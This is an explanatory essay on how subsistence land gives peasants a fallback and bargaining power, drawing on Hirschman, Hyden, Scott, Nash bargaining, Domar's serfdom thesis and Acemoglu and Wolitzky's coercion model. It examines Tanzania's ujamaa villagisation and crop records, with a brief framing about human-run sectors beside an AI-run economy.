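# Subsistence exit options and bargaining power: uncaptured peasants and human-run sectors beside an AI-run economy

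## What it means for peasants to have an exit option

An exit option, which economists call an outside option, is the ability to leave a relationship with a state, an employer or a market and live by other means. For a farming family, this ability usually depends on land. A household that can grow its own food can, at least for a while, refuse to sell its crops at a bad price, turn down a badly paid job or move away from a ruler who taxes too heavily. Since about 1980, several scholars of Africa and Southeast Asia have argued that peasants used this ability to resist control by states and markets. Critics reply that most peasants were never so independent.

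### Peasant households and what they produce

A peasant household is a family that works a small area of land, mainly with its own labour, and gets much of its living from what it grows there. Subsistence production is growing or making things mainly for the household's own use, including grain, housing, firewood and beer. *Farmer Power* (2016), an essay on the long quarrel between subsistence farmers and development officials, describes subsistence peasants as people who feed themselves and build their own homes while producing little for world markets. Few households fit that description fully. Williams (1986), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on African farmers, herders and the state, pointed out that peasants throughout Africa depend on selling things to pay for many goods, including a large share of their food.

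Most peasant households both grow their own food and earn money from crops or wages, and their exit option depends on how far they can move between the two. A family with two hectares might plant most of the land with maize, beans and cassava and the rest with cotton, while a son works for wages in town during the dry season. If the cotton price drops, the family can plant maize on the cotton land the following year. If wages fall, the son can come home and help to clear another field. The family still buys salt and sells something, but these shifts make it less dependent on the buyer and the employer. Some crops make shifting easier than others. The family can decide after the harvest whether to eat its maize or sell it, but it cannot eat cotton, and planting coffee trees would tie up the land for years.

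Peasants who grow their own food may still want to trade. Williams noted that African peasants in the colonial period took up new crops and grew much more for sale, except where governments stopped them. Writing about farmers after independence, Brett argued in *State Power and Economic Inefficiency* that even the poorest will produce as much as they can when conditions permit, and that output falls when the agencies that supply inputs and buy the crop break down. A retreat into subsistence is therefore hard to interpret. The family may have chosen it to escape a bad bargain, or it may be making do because the lorry that collected its cotton no longer comes.

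### Exit and voice

The usual vocabulary for withdrawal comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and complain, protest or organise to improve it, which he called voice. A diner who gets a bad meal exits by eating somewhere else next time, and uses voice by telling the manager. Hirschman thought economists had neglected voice and political scientists had neglected exit. He also treated exit as generally effortless and voice as demanding, since complaining takes time, effort and sometimes money. In a later essay on the book, he kept this reasoning for normal times but qualified it after the American protests that followed the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings.

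Peasants often find it hard to use voice, meaning to complain or press for change. In its 2018 declaration on peasants' rights, the UN General Assembly stressed that several factors make it difficult for rural people to make themselves heard. Hirschman expected people to use voice against a state more often than exit, because a state is so hard to leave. Azarya and Chazan argued that the reverse can happen in *Disengagement from the State in Africa* (1987), a study of Ghana and Guinea. Where a government ignores or silences complaint, leaving may be the only response people still have.

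Hirschman (1978) extended his scheme of exit and voice to states in *Exit, Voice, and the State*. He began with small societies in thinly populated forest and savannah, where people could leave a group and survive. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families who found a chief too demanding, or too poor at finding food in a lean season, left and joined another band. Hirschman concluded that no large state forms in such conditions, because the people who would have to obey it keep leaving. He also concluded that voice stays weak, because people who can walk away from a quarrel have little reason to build the councils, procedures and habits of argument that might settle it within the group.

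Hirschman found something similar in the mass emigration from Europe in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Many of the emigrants were actual or potential socialists, anarchists and reformers, and their departure reduced protest at home. A study of Italy in the decade before the First World War found that emigration and the socialist vote moved in opposite directions, though this correlation covers only one country over a short period. Hirschman also noted that many of the states people were leaving extended the vote in those years. He suggested that rulers may have found it safer to give rights to those who stayed once some of the most discontented had gone.

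Applied to peasants, the argument implies that a family that escapes a tax collector protects itself but may leave the tax unchanged, with one fewer household to object to it.

### The African claim and the Southeast Asian claim

The political scientist Goran Hyden argued in two books, published in 1980 and 1983, that African peasants differed from both tenants under a feudal lord and workers under capitalism. They owned their land, or at least had an undisputed right to till it, and could therefore evade much of what governments asked of them. He called them an uncaptured peasantry. By capture, he meant bringing peasants under the effective control of a state or market so that they must produce for it. Support from kin, neighbours and community, which he called the economy of affection, helped them to remain uncaptured. Hyden thought that African countries could not develop until someone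 had captured the peasants, a view that Williams attacked as a revival of the "white man's burden".

In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, Scott (2009) argued that the hill peoples of Southeast Asia are best understood as runaways, whose communities formed over two thousand years as people fled slavery, conscription, taxes, forced labour, epidemics and war in the valleys. Valley kingdoms had long regarded them as primitives whom civilisation had not yet reached. The uplands he described run from the Central Highlands of Vietnam to northeastern India and cover 2.5 million square kilometres, with about a hundred million people. He argued that the hill peoples' scattered settlements, mobility and even choice of crops helped to keep states away. He said the argument makes little sense after the Second World War, because railways, all-weather roads, aircraft and telephones let governments reach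 places that mountains had once protected.

Hyden's peasants exit by staying on their land and declining to cooperate, so they lose the option if they lose the land. Scott's peasants leave their land and need somewhere else to go.

### Leaving the official market, all markets or the state

Writers on this subject often speak of "withdrawal" without saying what the peasants withdrew from. The least drastic form of withdrawal is to leave the official market. Many African governments after independence gave a state marketing board the sole right to buy certain crops, and the board often paid low prices. A farmer could instead sell to a smuggler or a private trader, but would still depend on buyers as much as before. Williams described selling on the black market and refusing to sell as second-best solutions, and noted that peasants get worse prices on the black market, both as buyers and as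 sellers, than they would in an unregulated market.

Leaving all markets is much harder. In *A Great Leap Backward*, a hostile review of Hyden's second book, Mamdani listed the manufactured goods that a peasant household has to buy: at least a hoe, knife, machete and axe for work, and salt, soap, matches, paraffin, clothing, utensils and medicine for the home. He wrote that survival without these is "literally impossible", which is too strong as a general claim, since people farmed for thousands of years without matches or paraffin. But the list is a fair guide to what a household would have to make or do without, and a family with no hoe cannot make much use of its land.

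A household that gave up trade altogether would still have to deal with the state. Mamdani wrote that two strings tie the peasant, one to the market and one to the state. The second consists of annual taxes and compulsory "contributions" of cash or labour for roads, wells, schools or the ruling party. A peasant may dodge any one of these demands but, in Mamdani's view, can escape them all only by crossing the border, and would then be subject to another state. Scott's hill peoples could live outside states only because, for centuries, no state effectively governed large areas of land.

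A household's ties to the state and to the market also affect each other. A tax payable in cash forces a household that would rather grow only food to sell a crop or send someone out to work. Evidence of one kind of withdrawal is also poor evidence of another. If half of a country's cocoa is smuggled across the border, the farmers who grow it have escaped the marketing board, but they are still producing for a market.

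### Fallback and leverage

Suppose a woman earns 500 dollars a week behind the counter of a bakery. She owns her house, lets out a room and grows vegetables, so without the job she would still have the equivalent of 400 dollars a week to live on. This is her fallback, meaning what a party has to live on if it withdraws or if no agreement is reached. It lets her refuse any wage below 400 dollars and leave if her manager is abusive. Her leverage is the loss that her withdrawal would impose on the other party. She has very little, because ten people have applied for jobs like hers and the bakery would lose only a morning to interviews if she resigned. Her threat to leave is therefore credible, but the manager can ignore it. Her colleague, the only person who knows how to repair the oven, has more leverage because the bakery would close for a week without him, but his fallback is poor because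 he is in debt and cannot miss a pay cheque.

A person can have a fallback without leverage, because a fallback depends on what she owns and can do for herself, while leverage depends on how much the other side needs her and how easily it can replace her. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, describe power as being at work when people can reach their goals only by influencing others or getting free of others' influence. A fallback helps mostly with getting free. To change what the other side does, a person usually needs leverage as well.

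Writers on labour often treat leverage and a fallback as the same thing. The sociologist Beverly Silver uses the term "marketplace power" for the strength workers get from labour market conditions. According to a summary of her work by the political group Revolutionary Socialism in the 21st Century, this includes scarce skills and full employment, as well as a welfare system or a family to fall back on. Scarce skills are leverage because they make a worker hard to replace, but a family with a spare room is a fallback, since an employer loses nothing when a worker has one.

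Hirschman asked whether a group that loses members does anything about it. The anthropological studies he used contained little on this, but he guessed that when people left after a quarrel, those who remained were probably glad to see them go. Rulers, however, had to treat merchants with some care, because merchants could send their wealth abroad, as Montesquieu and Adam Smith both observed in the eighteenth century. Smith added that a country which drove capital away would dry up its own revenue, because capital employed labour and cultivated land. Landowners had no such protection, because they could not move their land abroad.

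Even when a government or landlord is hurt by people leaving, that does not guarantee better treatment for them. Hirschman compared Ireland and East Germany, whose governments were both alarmed by emigration in the 1950s. Ireland, which was losing about 15 in every thousand residents each year by the end of the decade, adopted a national plan in 1958 to develop the economy and keep people at home, while East Germany built the Berlin Wall. Hirschman also noted an old argument that plentiful empty land can lead landlords to introduce slavery, because force is one way to keep workers who could easily leave and farm for themselves.

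The effect of peasants' withdrawal also depends on who bears the loss. By Williams's account, the low crop prices of the 1970s and 1980s greatly damaged African governments' revenues, because farmers legally exported less. The policies continued anyway. The people who could have changed them did not bear the treasury's loss, and officials and their friends were making large profits from import licences, foreign exchange and smuggling. Shortages also made their favours more valuable.

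The same question arises for people living beside an AI-run economy, where AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions. A human-run sector, where people work and make decisions largely without AI, might give them food, shelter and jobs to fall back on. Rulers lost grain, labour and soldiers when their peasants left, but it is much less clear what an AI-run economy would lose if people withdrew from it.

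## Theory: when the ability to leave gives bargaining power

### Splitting the gain from an agreement

Economists usually use a theory by the mathematician John Nash to analyse how a fallback affects pay. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but have to agree on how. He measured each person's gain relative to what they would have without cooperation. He assumed that they would not settle for one agreement if another would make both of them better off, that two people in identical positions would gain equally, and that removing bargains they would not have chosen anyway would change nothing. From this he proved that they would choose the agreement with the largest product of the two gains. For the same total gain, a more even split has a larger product, so gains of 30 and 30 multiply to 900, while gains of 50 and 10 multiply to 500.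 When the two can pay each other in money, the predicted agreement usually gives both the same profit.

For a worker and an employer, this means that each gets their fallback plus half of whatever the agreement adds:

$$w = d_W + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(Y - d_W - d_E)$$

Here $w$ is the worker's pay, $Y$ is what she produces for the employer, and $d_W$ and $d_E$ are the fallbacks of the worker and the employer. Suppose she produces 100, she could get 40 from a plot of land, and the employer would have nothing without her. Agreement then adds 60 to what they would have separately, so she is paid 40 plus half of 60, which is 70. The table gives the result for other fallbacks.

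| Worker could live on | Employer could make without her | Gain to share | Worker gets | Employer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 40 | 50 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 40, from the plot | 60, without her |

If the plot loses half its value, her pay falls by 10, even if she never goes back to farm it. If the employer finds a way to make 50 without her, her pay falls to 45, although her plot is as good as before. Once he can make 60 or more without her, he gains nothing by hiring her, because she would bring in 100 and he would have to pay her at least 40. She can still get 40 from the plot, but she can no longer use it to bargain with him.

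The even split depends on Nash's assumption that the two are equally skilled bargainers who fully know each other's preferences. Later economists gave the two gains different weights to allow for unequal skill or patience. If the worker gets only a quarter of the gain, she earns 55 with the better plot and 40 with the worse one. Losing half the plot would then reduce her earnings by 15, compared with 10 under an even split, so a fallback matters more the weaker a bargainer is. In laboratory experiments, people tend to respond less to changes in their fallbacks than Nash's formula implies, and many split the whole sum evenly.

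*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended Nash's 1950 theory to bargains in which one person can threaten to harm the other. Suppose the employer could send men to trample half the worker's crop, at a cost of 5 to himself. If she believes he would do it, her fallback is 20 and his is minus 5, and her pay drops from 70 to 62.5 even though he never carries out the threat. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026), which applies bargaining theory to people and AI, points out that a party's fallback can therefore be worse than what it had before the two sides met.

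### A field at home and land far away

Whether the plot belongs in Nash's formula depends on when the worker can use it. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied two people who take turns making offers. If each round of delay does them little harm, their agreement will be close to Nash's solution, as long as that solution is calculated with the right fallback. If they settle because they are impatient, the right fallback is what each lives on during the dispute. If they settle because they fear that the talks will collapse, it is what each would have if the talks did collapse.

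Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, complained that economists often put outside options into the bargaining formula indiscriminately. In their analysis, an outside option affects the deal only if the person would actually leave for it, and this prediction did well in their experiment. Suppose the worker can take up the plot only by quitting for good, and neither side earns anything while they bargain. If the plot is worth 40, they would split the 100 evenly, because she would not give up 50 to get 40. Cutting the plot's value to 20 would not change her pay. If the plot were worth 60, however, the employer would have to pay her 60 to keep her.

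A family with a full granary and a field beside the house can feed itself during a dispute with a landlord or a crop buyer, which strengthens its bargaining position even if it expects to settle. Unclaimed forest three weeks' walk away, where the first harvest is a year off, helps only if the family would be better off there than under the terms on offer.

### Subsistence as a wage floor

So far the employer has faced one worker. If a second worker with an identical plot is available and would accept 40, the employer can make 60 without the first, as the last row of the table shows. *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (Lewis, 1954) builds a theory of economic growth on a similar situation. It divides a poor country's economy into a capitalist sector, such as its mines, plantations and factories, and a subsistence sector of peasants, petty traders and casual workers. Lewis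 argued that countries such as Egypt, India and Jamaica had so many people for the available land and capital that capitalists could hire as many unskilled workers as they wanted without raising wages. He did not apply this to parts of Africa where male labour was scarce.

In Lewis's theory, earnings in the subsistence sector set a floor under wages, because a man will not leave the family farm for a wage worth less than he could consume at home. Suppose five adults harvest 200 and eat 40 each. If the youngest leaves, the other four might work harder and still harvest 200. But he would lose his 40, so an employer has to offer him at least that much. The floor is less secure if the family rents its land, because in a crowded country the landlord will probably raise the rent until the family has only a conventional minimum to live on. In practice, Lewis wrote, wages were usually 30 per cent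 or more above subsistence earnings, partly because towns were expensive and people disliked regimented work.

As long as there are surplus workers, better factory machinery raises profits but not wages, whereas better seeds on peasant farms raise factory wages too. Lewis wrote that capitalists therefore have "a direct interest in holding down the productivity of the subsistence workers". He said that plantation owners with influence in government would not use it to get farming advice or land for peasants, and often worked to turn them off their land. He accused every imperial power in Africa of impoverishing the subsistence economy by taking land, demanding forced labour or imposing taxes that drove people to work for wages.

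This interest is stronger when workers have no leverage. In the two-person bargain, an employer who reduces the value of the plot by 20 saves only 10 in wages. If the wage is at the floor, he saves the full 20 on every worker. For the same reason, peasant farms are valuable even to people who have left them, since a miner's wage depends partly on how well his cousins at home can eat.

### Free land and serfdom

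Lewis's employers could get workers without forcing anyone because workers were plentiful, but employers struggle to hire where land is plentiful and people are few. *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (Domar 1970), first circulated as the working paper *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969), begins with a country where equally good land is available everywhere and farming needs only land and labour. If a family there can grow 100 on its own farm, a landowner has to offer it at least 100 to work his fields, which is everything it would produce for him. He gains nothing by hiring, so family farms take up the land and nobody can live on rent. Domar accepted that a few estates would survive on unusually good land or with better equipment, as in the American North, but not enough to support a large class of landowners.

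A government that wants such a class can create it in two steps. First it gives the class all the land, so that peasants have to work for a landowner. This achieves little by itself, because the landowners compete for scarce workers and bid their pay back up to nearly 100. The government then forbids the peasants to move. The landowner no longer has to outbid his neighbours, so he can leave the family 40 to live on and take the other 60. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but not all three.

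Domar took the idea from Russian history, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. Moscow was fighting long wars and could not pay its soldiers from taxes, so it gave them estates. Meanwhile the conquest of the Volga, which began in 1552, opened up better soil, and peasants left the centre to escape high taxes, Ivan the Terrible's persecutions and Crimean raids. The greatest landowners could attract peasants with privileges and protection, so they favoured free movement. The soldiers kept losing peasants to them and wanted the state to stop peasants from leaving. Ivan and the later civil wars weakened the great landowners, and the peasants lost their most useful allies.

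The Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer had made much the same argument in 1900, claiming that slavery and serfdom could exist only where land or other resources were open to everyone. Domar thought Nieboer had ignored the role of government. Without government action, free land produces free farmers, and serfdom can outlast the free land that first made it profitable. Russia introduced serfdom in eighteenth-century Ukraine after free land had run out. Domar therefore conceded that free land was neither necessary nor sufficient for serfdom. Conning's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, a later mathematical version of Domar's argument, adds the initial ownership of land and the technology of farming to the explanation.

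Domar had more trouble explaining England after the Black Death. The plague killed so many people that land became plentiful, but serfdom did not come back. Domar wondered whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need a lot of land and few workers, but found that wool exports had fallen by 27 per cent between 1350 and 1400. He fell back on a political explanation. He thought landowners were too divided to push the government into restoring serfdom, because those who had lost most of their peasants would have wanted free movement, so that they could attract new ones, while those who had lost few would have wanted to stop it.

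Domar also described how serfdom might end without anyone defeating it. If the population grows until a free worker can earn only enough to survive, a landlord saves almost nothing by owning people. He can free them and live on rent, because they have nowhere better to go.

### How much force an employer uses

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, modelled an employer who can use force as well as pay. He first spends money on "guns", their word for armed guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and anything else that harms a worker who refuses him. He then offers the worker a contract with a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. If she refuses, she gets the value of her exit option minus the harm the guns do to her. With an exit option worth 40 and guns that do 10 of harm, she will accept any contract worth at least 30 to her. If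 she accepts, she chooses how hard to work, and more effort makes success more likely.

It would be natural to expect the employer to respond to a better exit option by buying more guns. Acemoglu and Wolitzky proved that in their model he buys fewer:

1. When the worker's exit option improves, the employer has to promise a higher wage for success to keep her.
2. Effort now costs him more, because the harder she works, the more often he has to pay that wage. He settles for less effort.
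3. With less effort, the work succeeds less often, so he pays the wage less often.
4. Guns are useful to him because they let him offer a lower wage for success. If he pays it less often, they save him less, and he buys fewer of them.

Suppose that guards cost 6 and let the employer cut this wage by 10. He hires them if the work succeeds eight times out of ten, because they save him 8 on average, but not if it succeeds five times out of ten, because they then save him only 5. The worker gains from both the better exit option and the reduction in threats, so raising the value of her exit option by 10 is worth more than 10 to her, compared with 5 in the equal Nash bargain.

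The two models differ even more over what happens when the worker becomes more valuable to the employer. In the Nash bargain, if the woman with the plot came to produce 120 instead of 100, her pay would rise from 70 to 80. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a more valuable product makes the employer want more effort, so he buys more guns and the worker ends up worse off. Being more valuable to the employer therefore helps a worker if she can safely refuse an offer, but can expose her to violence if she cannot.

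The result depends on the employer being unable to dictate effort and on the worker having no money to forfeit. Acemoglu and Wolitzky noted that if the employer could command the best level of effort, the amount of coercion would no longer depend on the worker's exit option. Their argument is therefore less convincing for work that an overseer can easily watch and measure. They also assumed that employers do not compete for workers and that the law permits coercion.

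A worker who runs away may end up with another employer who uses force. Suppose that free work in a town pays 40 and that every such employer does 10 of harm to anyone who refuses him. If all runaways reach the town, refusal is worth 30. If half of them end up with another such employer each time they run, it is worth 20, and if four out of five do, it is worth minus 10. Each employer's use of force therefore weakens the bargaining position of other employers' workers. The VoxEU article *Labour coercion and outside options* distinguishes punishing workers from reducing what they could earn elsewhere, and notes that employers who do both can punish more severely.

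### Why a shortage of workers can push either way

A plague that kills many farm workers also reduces the harvest, so the price of grain may rise. Each surviving worker's effort is then worth more to a landlord, which gives the landlord more reason to use force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this the labour demand effect and compare it to Domar's argument. But towns are also short of workers, and if they pay more, peasants have somewhere better to run to. This outside option effect reduces coercion.

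In the model, coercion increases when the value of what the worker produces for the landlord rises by more than the wage she could earn elsewhere. If the value of her work rises from 100 to 120 and the town wage from 40 to 50, the gap between them widens from 60 to 70 and coercion increases. If the town wage rises to 70 instead, the gap narrows to 50 and coercion falls. A shortage of workers can also discourage coercion if landlords have to pay for guards before they know how many workers they will have, because more of that money is wasted.

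Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggested that this could explain why serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death but grew harsher in the east when population fell there (the "second serfdom"). Western towns may have given peasants a much better alternative. In the east, towns were few and weak, and western demand for grain made peasants' labour more valuable to their lords.

Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* tested the theory on 1757 records from 11,349 villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. Villages with more land per household had to do more forced labour. *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* (2018), their summary of the research, reported that in most villages 10 per cent more land per household went with about 2 to 3.4 per cent more forced labour by people alone, and 5 to 10 per cent more by people working with animals. Being near a town did not reduce forced labour.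 Only 3 or 4 per cent of people in the Habsburg Empire, which included Bohemia, lived in towns of more than 5,000, and Bohemian towns restricted rural crafts that competed with their own citizens. The study compares villages at a single date, so it is also possible that heavy labour duties drove families away and left more land for those who remained.

The link between land and forced labour weakened where land was most plentiful. Klein and Ogilvie think this was because serfs there needed most of their time just to feed themselves. After the Thirty Years' War, lords even temporarily exempted some badly depopulated villages from forced labour.

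### Whether rulers can close the exit

Domar and Acemoglu and Wolitzky seem to disagree about good exit options because they ask different questions. Domar asks when a government will change the law for all landlords, and in his account landlords want serfdom because peasants can live so well without them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky take the law and the cost of force as given and ask how much force one employer will use. In their account, better alternatives protect workers from coercion.

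The better the exit option, the more landowners gain by closing it, so the outcome depends on whether they can close it and what that would cost. If the family can grow 100 on free land and survive on 40, its landlord would gain 60 by preventing it from leaving. If patrols, passes and courts cost 20 per family, landowners have good reason to press for serfdom. If the frontier is so long and easy to cross that stopping people would cost 70, they would do better to let the family go. But landowners may support controls that cost more than they are worth if the treasury bears most of the expense.

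Difficult country raises the cost, and so do towns and rival lords who take in runaways. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion increases when force becomes cheaper or escape becomes harder. The model does not explain who sets the cost of force or the difficulty of escape, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky said that a full account would need a theory of politics. Domar made the same point, writing that he could not explain the government's choices without help from historians and political scientists.

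Rulers can also close an exit by law while leaving the land or refuge intact. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2015) describes Caribbean planters who used courts and police to keep former slaves from farming for themselves. *Refuge and Resistance* (Links, Martin and von Fintel, 2026) studies mission stations in the Cape Colony, where pass laws put these refuges largely out of workers' reach.

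## Tanzania: the case for an uncaptured peasantry

Hyden based his case on Tanzania, where the government spent the decade after 1967 trying to move scattered farmers into villages and direct what they grew. His evidence that peasants defeated this effort also reflects the effects of prices, bad planning and force.

### Hyden's argument

Hyden set out the argument in *Beyond Ujamaa in Tanzania* (1980), after more than ten years of fieldwork there, and extended it to the rest of Africa in *No Shortcuts to Progress* (1983). The argument starts with the availability of land. Tanzanian farmers worked mostly with hand hoes, and Hyden thought they were short of labour, not land. Spalding (1996), in *The Tanzanian peasant and Ujamaa*, notes that until recently anyone could get land there by clearing it, and that families often left a village to find better fields or get away from a quarrel.

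Land alone is a risky fallback, because a failed harvest or a sick adult can leave a family hungry. In Hyden's account, peasants covered that risk through the economy of affection, in which relatives and neighbours helped each other with farm work and in times of distress, so a family in trouble did not have to turn to the state or an employer.

The government, meanwhile, depended on the peasants. Farming produced about half of Tanzania's national income and almost all its exports, but officials were not landlords and could not threaten a family with eviction. If Hyden was right, the peasants had a fallback and leverage, and could ignore most of what the government asked of them. Staudt quotes his slogan for this, "small is powerful", in *Beyond Ujamaa in Tanzania*, a review that shares the book's title.

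Hyden also thought these kinship ties reached into the government. Politicians owed their positions to networks of relatives and supporters, who expected jobs and favours in return. He concluded that peasant society had absorbed the state, when development required the reverse. *A Cultural Analysis of the Economy of Affection and the Uncaptured Peasantry in Tanzania* summarises another part of the thesis, that such obligations bind townspeople as well as villagers and make it hard for anyone to build up capital.

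Hyden saw the peasants' independence as a problem to overcome. Mamdani quotes him as saying that the challenge for Africa's rulers was "how to capture a multitude of small producers" for the benefit of the national economy. In the first book, he argued that price incentives, administrative reform and political education had little effect on peasants, and Staudt found him vague about whether the state should use force instead. In the second, he wanted foreign donors to bypass governments, strengthen markets and help a capitalist class to grow. The two positions are compatible if prices influence only people who already depend on buying and selling. Hyden returned to both his concepts in *Sam Maghimbi, Rural Society and the Economy of Affection* (2014).

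### Villages by invitation

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, committed the country to socialism and self-reliance in the Arusha Declaration of 1967. The government nationalised the banks and large industries. Ibhawoh and Dibua (2003) explain in *Deconstructing Ujamaa* that foreign aid had arrived late and in unsuitable forms, so Nyerere looked to agriculture to pay for development. His rural policy was called ujamaa, a Swahili word usually translated as "familyhood". Families were to leave their scattered homesteads, live together in villages and farm some of the land in common.

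Nyerere believed that Africans had traditionally lived much like this. Spalding thinks he misread the past. In her account, precolonial communities in Tanzania varied widely, but most had weak central authority and left families free to run their own affairs or move away.

At first, Nyerere insisted that nobody could be forced to join an ujamaa village. If twenty people discussed the idea and only seven agreed, he wrote, the village should begin with seven. *Peasants and Bureaucrats* (Coulson 1975) describes how officials took over from 1969, promising services and equipment to any group that called itself an ujamaa village. Many unproductive villages received a lot of aid. In the Rufiji valley, some villages that officials had registered as producer co-operatives, the most advanced kind, had no communal farming. By 1973, about two million people, or 15 per cent of the population, lived in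 ujamaa villages.

People accepted the services and neglected the communal field, which seems to fit Hyden's idea of an uncaptured peasantry, but there is a simpler explanation. If fifty families share a harvest equally, a family that does extra work worth 100 shillings gets 2 shillings for it on the communal field and all 100 on its own plot. Nyerere himself had noted that everyone on a communal project might do only as much as the laziest member.

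A few villages farmed together by choice. The best known belonged to the Ruvuma Development Association, which villagers had started themselves in the early 1960s and which inspired many of Nyerere's ideas. The ruling party, TANU, banned it in 1969, officially because it had become a focus of opposition, but Coulson suspected that the party found it too self-reliant. Banning an association was much easier than stopping families from quietly neglecting a communal plot.

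### Villages by order

Officials then began moving whole districts at a time, in what they called operations. In 1971 more than 30,000 families in the dry Dodoma region moved into 190 villages, and government tractors ploughed 21,000 acres for them. In Iringa, the regional commissioner, Dr Klerruu, tried to confront the large maize farmers of Ismani, and one of them shot him on Christmas Day 1971.

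On 6 November 1973, Nyerere made living in a village compulsory and gave the country until the end of 1976 to comply. He later compared the compulsion to vaccination. *The Political Economy of Agricultural Development in Kenya and Tanzania* (Johnston 1989) reports that officials in several regions rounded up large numbers of people at short notice and trucked them to sites several miles away. In some cases they destroyed the old houses so that nobody could go back. By October 1974, leaders in the Mwanza region announced that more than a million people there had moved.

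Mueller (1979), in *Landing the Middle Peasantry*, counts 13 million people, or 85 per cent of the national population, in some 8,000 official villages, but not all of them had moved. Officials exempted densely settled areas such as the coffee and banana farms on Kilimanjaro. Briggs (1979), in *Villagisation and the 1974–6 Economic Crisis in Tanzania*, notes that in the Rufiji delta officials created villages by drawing boundaries around people where they already lived. Johnston reports that about half the population moved within two years, which would still be one of the largest resettlements in African history.

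Officials wanted the villages beside main roads, whatever the soil was like. In Karagwe they moved people from fertile valleys up to the hilltop roads, and in nearby Kibondo they moved people from fertile hills down to the valley road. In Mwanza they built houses on the best cotton land. Some farmers now had to walk five to seven miles to their fields and could no longer protect their crops from animals and thieves. Mueller cites one case in which agricultural production fell by half.

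As planting declined, most districts revived colonial bye-laws that set a minimum area for each family to cultivate. In Dodoma a man had to plant six acres for each wife, and he could not use a bus, train or plane without an identity card from the party proving that he had. Coulson also mentions plans in the western regions to send runaway villagers home, which suggests that a fair number had left. In 1976 the government abolished the farmers' co-operatives and made state agencies, called crop authorities, the official buyers of almost every crop.

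### What happened to the crops

Johnston's figures for the main export crops give average annual production, in thousands of tons, over two-year periods:

| Crop | 1966/67–1967/68 | 1971/72–1972/73 | 1976/77–1977/78 | 1984/85–1985/86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 75 | 71 | 65 | 47 |
| Coffee | 46 | 49 | 51 | 50 |
| Cashew nuts | 79 | 122 | 82 | 38 (1983–84) |
| Tea | 7 | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Sisal | 223 | 169 | 105 | 46 (1983–84) |

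Sisal, a fibre used for rope, had the largest fall, but it is weak evidence about peasants because it grew mainly on plantations and was losing its market to synthetic fibres. Cotton and cashew nuts are better evidence because smallholders grew most of them. Cotton output fell by more than a third over the whole period, and cashew output by more than two-thirds from its level in the early 1970s. Coffee output hardly changed, perhaps because abandoning coffee trees was harder than switching from cotton to maize. Cashews also grow on trees, but growers whom officials had moved several miles away might have found them difficult to tend.

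Records of food crops mostly cover what farmers sold to the state, and nobody knew how much they grew. Official purchases of the main food crops fell sharply between 1970/71 and 1974/75, recovered in the late 1970s and fell again in the early 1980s. By 1985, after years of rapid growth in the towns, purchases per head were 15 to 20 per cent of their 1970 level. Net imports of maize, rice and wheat rose from 13,000 tons in 1966/67 to nearly 450,000 tons in 1973/74, then fell to about 270,000 tons the next year and 190,000 the year after.

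The timing of the food crisis suggests that the forced moves were only part of the cause. Official purchases were already falling before Nyerere's order, and imports peaked in the year he gave it, before most of the moves took place. Drought was partly responsible, although some writers doubt that the rainfall records support this. Coulson also blamed the earlier operations, which had reduced sales from productive areas such as Ismani. The moves of 1974 probably prolonged the shortage by taking people off good land and disrupting planting.

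The later recovery fits Hyden's argument poorly. Peasants sold more food to the state in the late 1970s, although they still had their land and their relatives. Mueller mentions that after the crisis the government and foreign lenders offered better prices for food crops, along with seed and fertiliser on credit. The weather may also have helped, but Hyden's critics would expect peasants to respond to prices.

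### Leaving the state's buyers for better ones

The rival explanation is that farmers stopped selling to the state because it paid badly. Ellis (1982), in *Agricultural price policy in Tanzania*, calculated that real prices and incomes from official crop sales fell substantially during the 1970s. Ellis (1983), in *Agricultural marketing and peasant-state transfers in Tanzania*, traced how the marketing system moved resources from peasants to the state while becoming less efficient. Farmers' share of the value of their crops fell from about 66 per cent in 1970 to 42 per cent in 1980. An overvalued currency reduced export prices further.

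Food growers could avoid the official price by selling on the parallel market, to private traders who broke the state's monopoly. Johnston cites estimates that about 75 per cent of the maize and 80 per cent of the rice that farmers sold from the 1970s to 1984 went to these traders. So even when the state's warehouses were empty, many farmers were still growing food for sale. Wheat, which came mainly from large state farms, went mostly to the official buyer.

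Export growers had fewer alternatives, because hardly anyone in Tanzania except the state would buy raw cotton. Some farmers near the border sold their coffee in Kenya and used the money to bring back scarce consumer goods. This coffee may well be missing from the official figures.

Maize sales provide a useful test because the government paid the same price everywhere, whatever the cost of transport to Dar es Salaam, the largest city. Suppose the government paid 80 shillings a bag and a private trader could sell the bag in the city for 120. If bribes and risk cost the trader 15 shillings, and transport cost 5 from a nearby farm but 30 from a distant one, he could pay the nearby farmer up to 100 and the distant farmer up to 75. The nearby farmer would sell to the trader and the distant one to the state. Actual sales roughly followed this pattern. The remote Southern Highlands became the main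 source of official maize purchases, while deliveries from areas closer to Dar es Salaam fell. The economy of affection does not easily explain this, since it is hard to see why it would have weakened in the highlands and grown stronger near the city.

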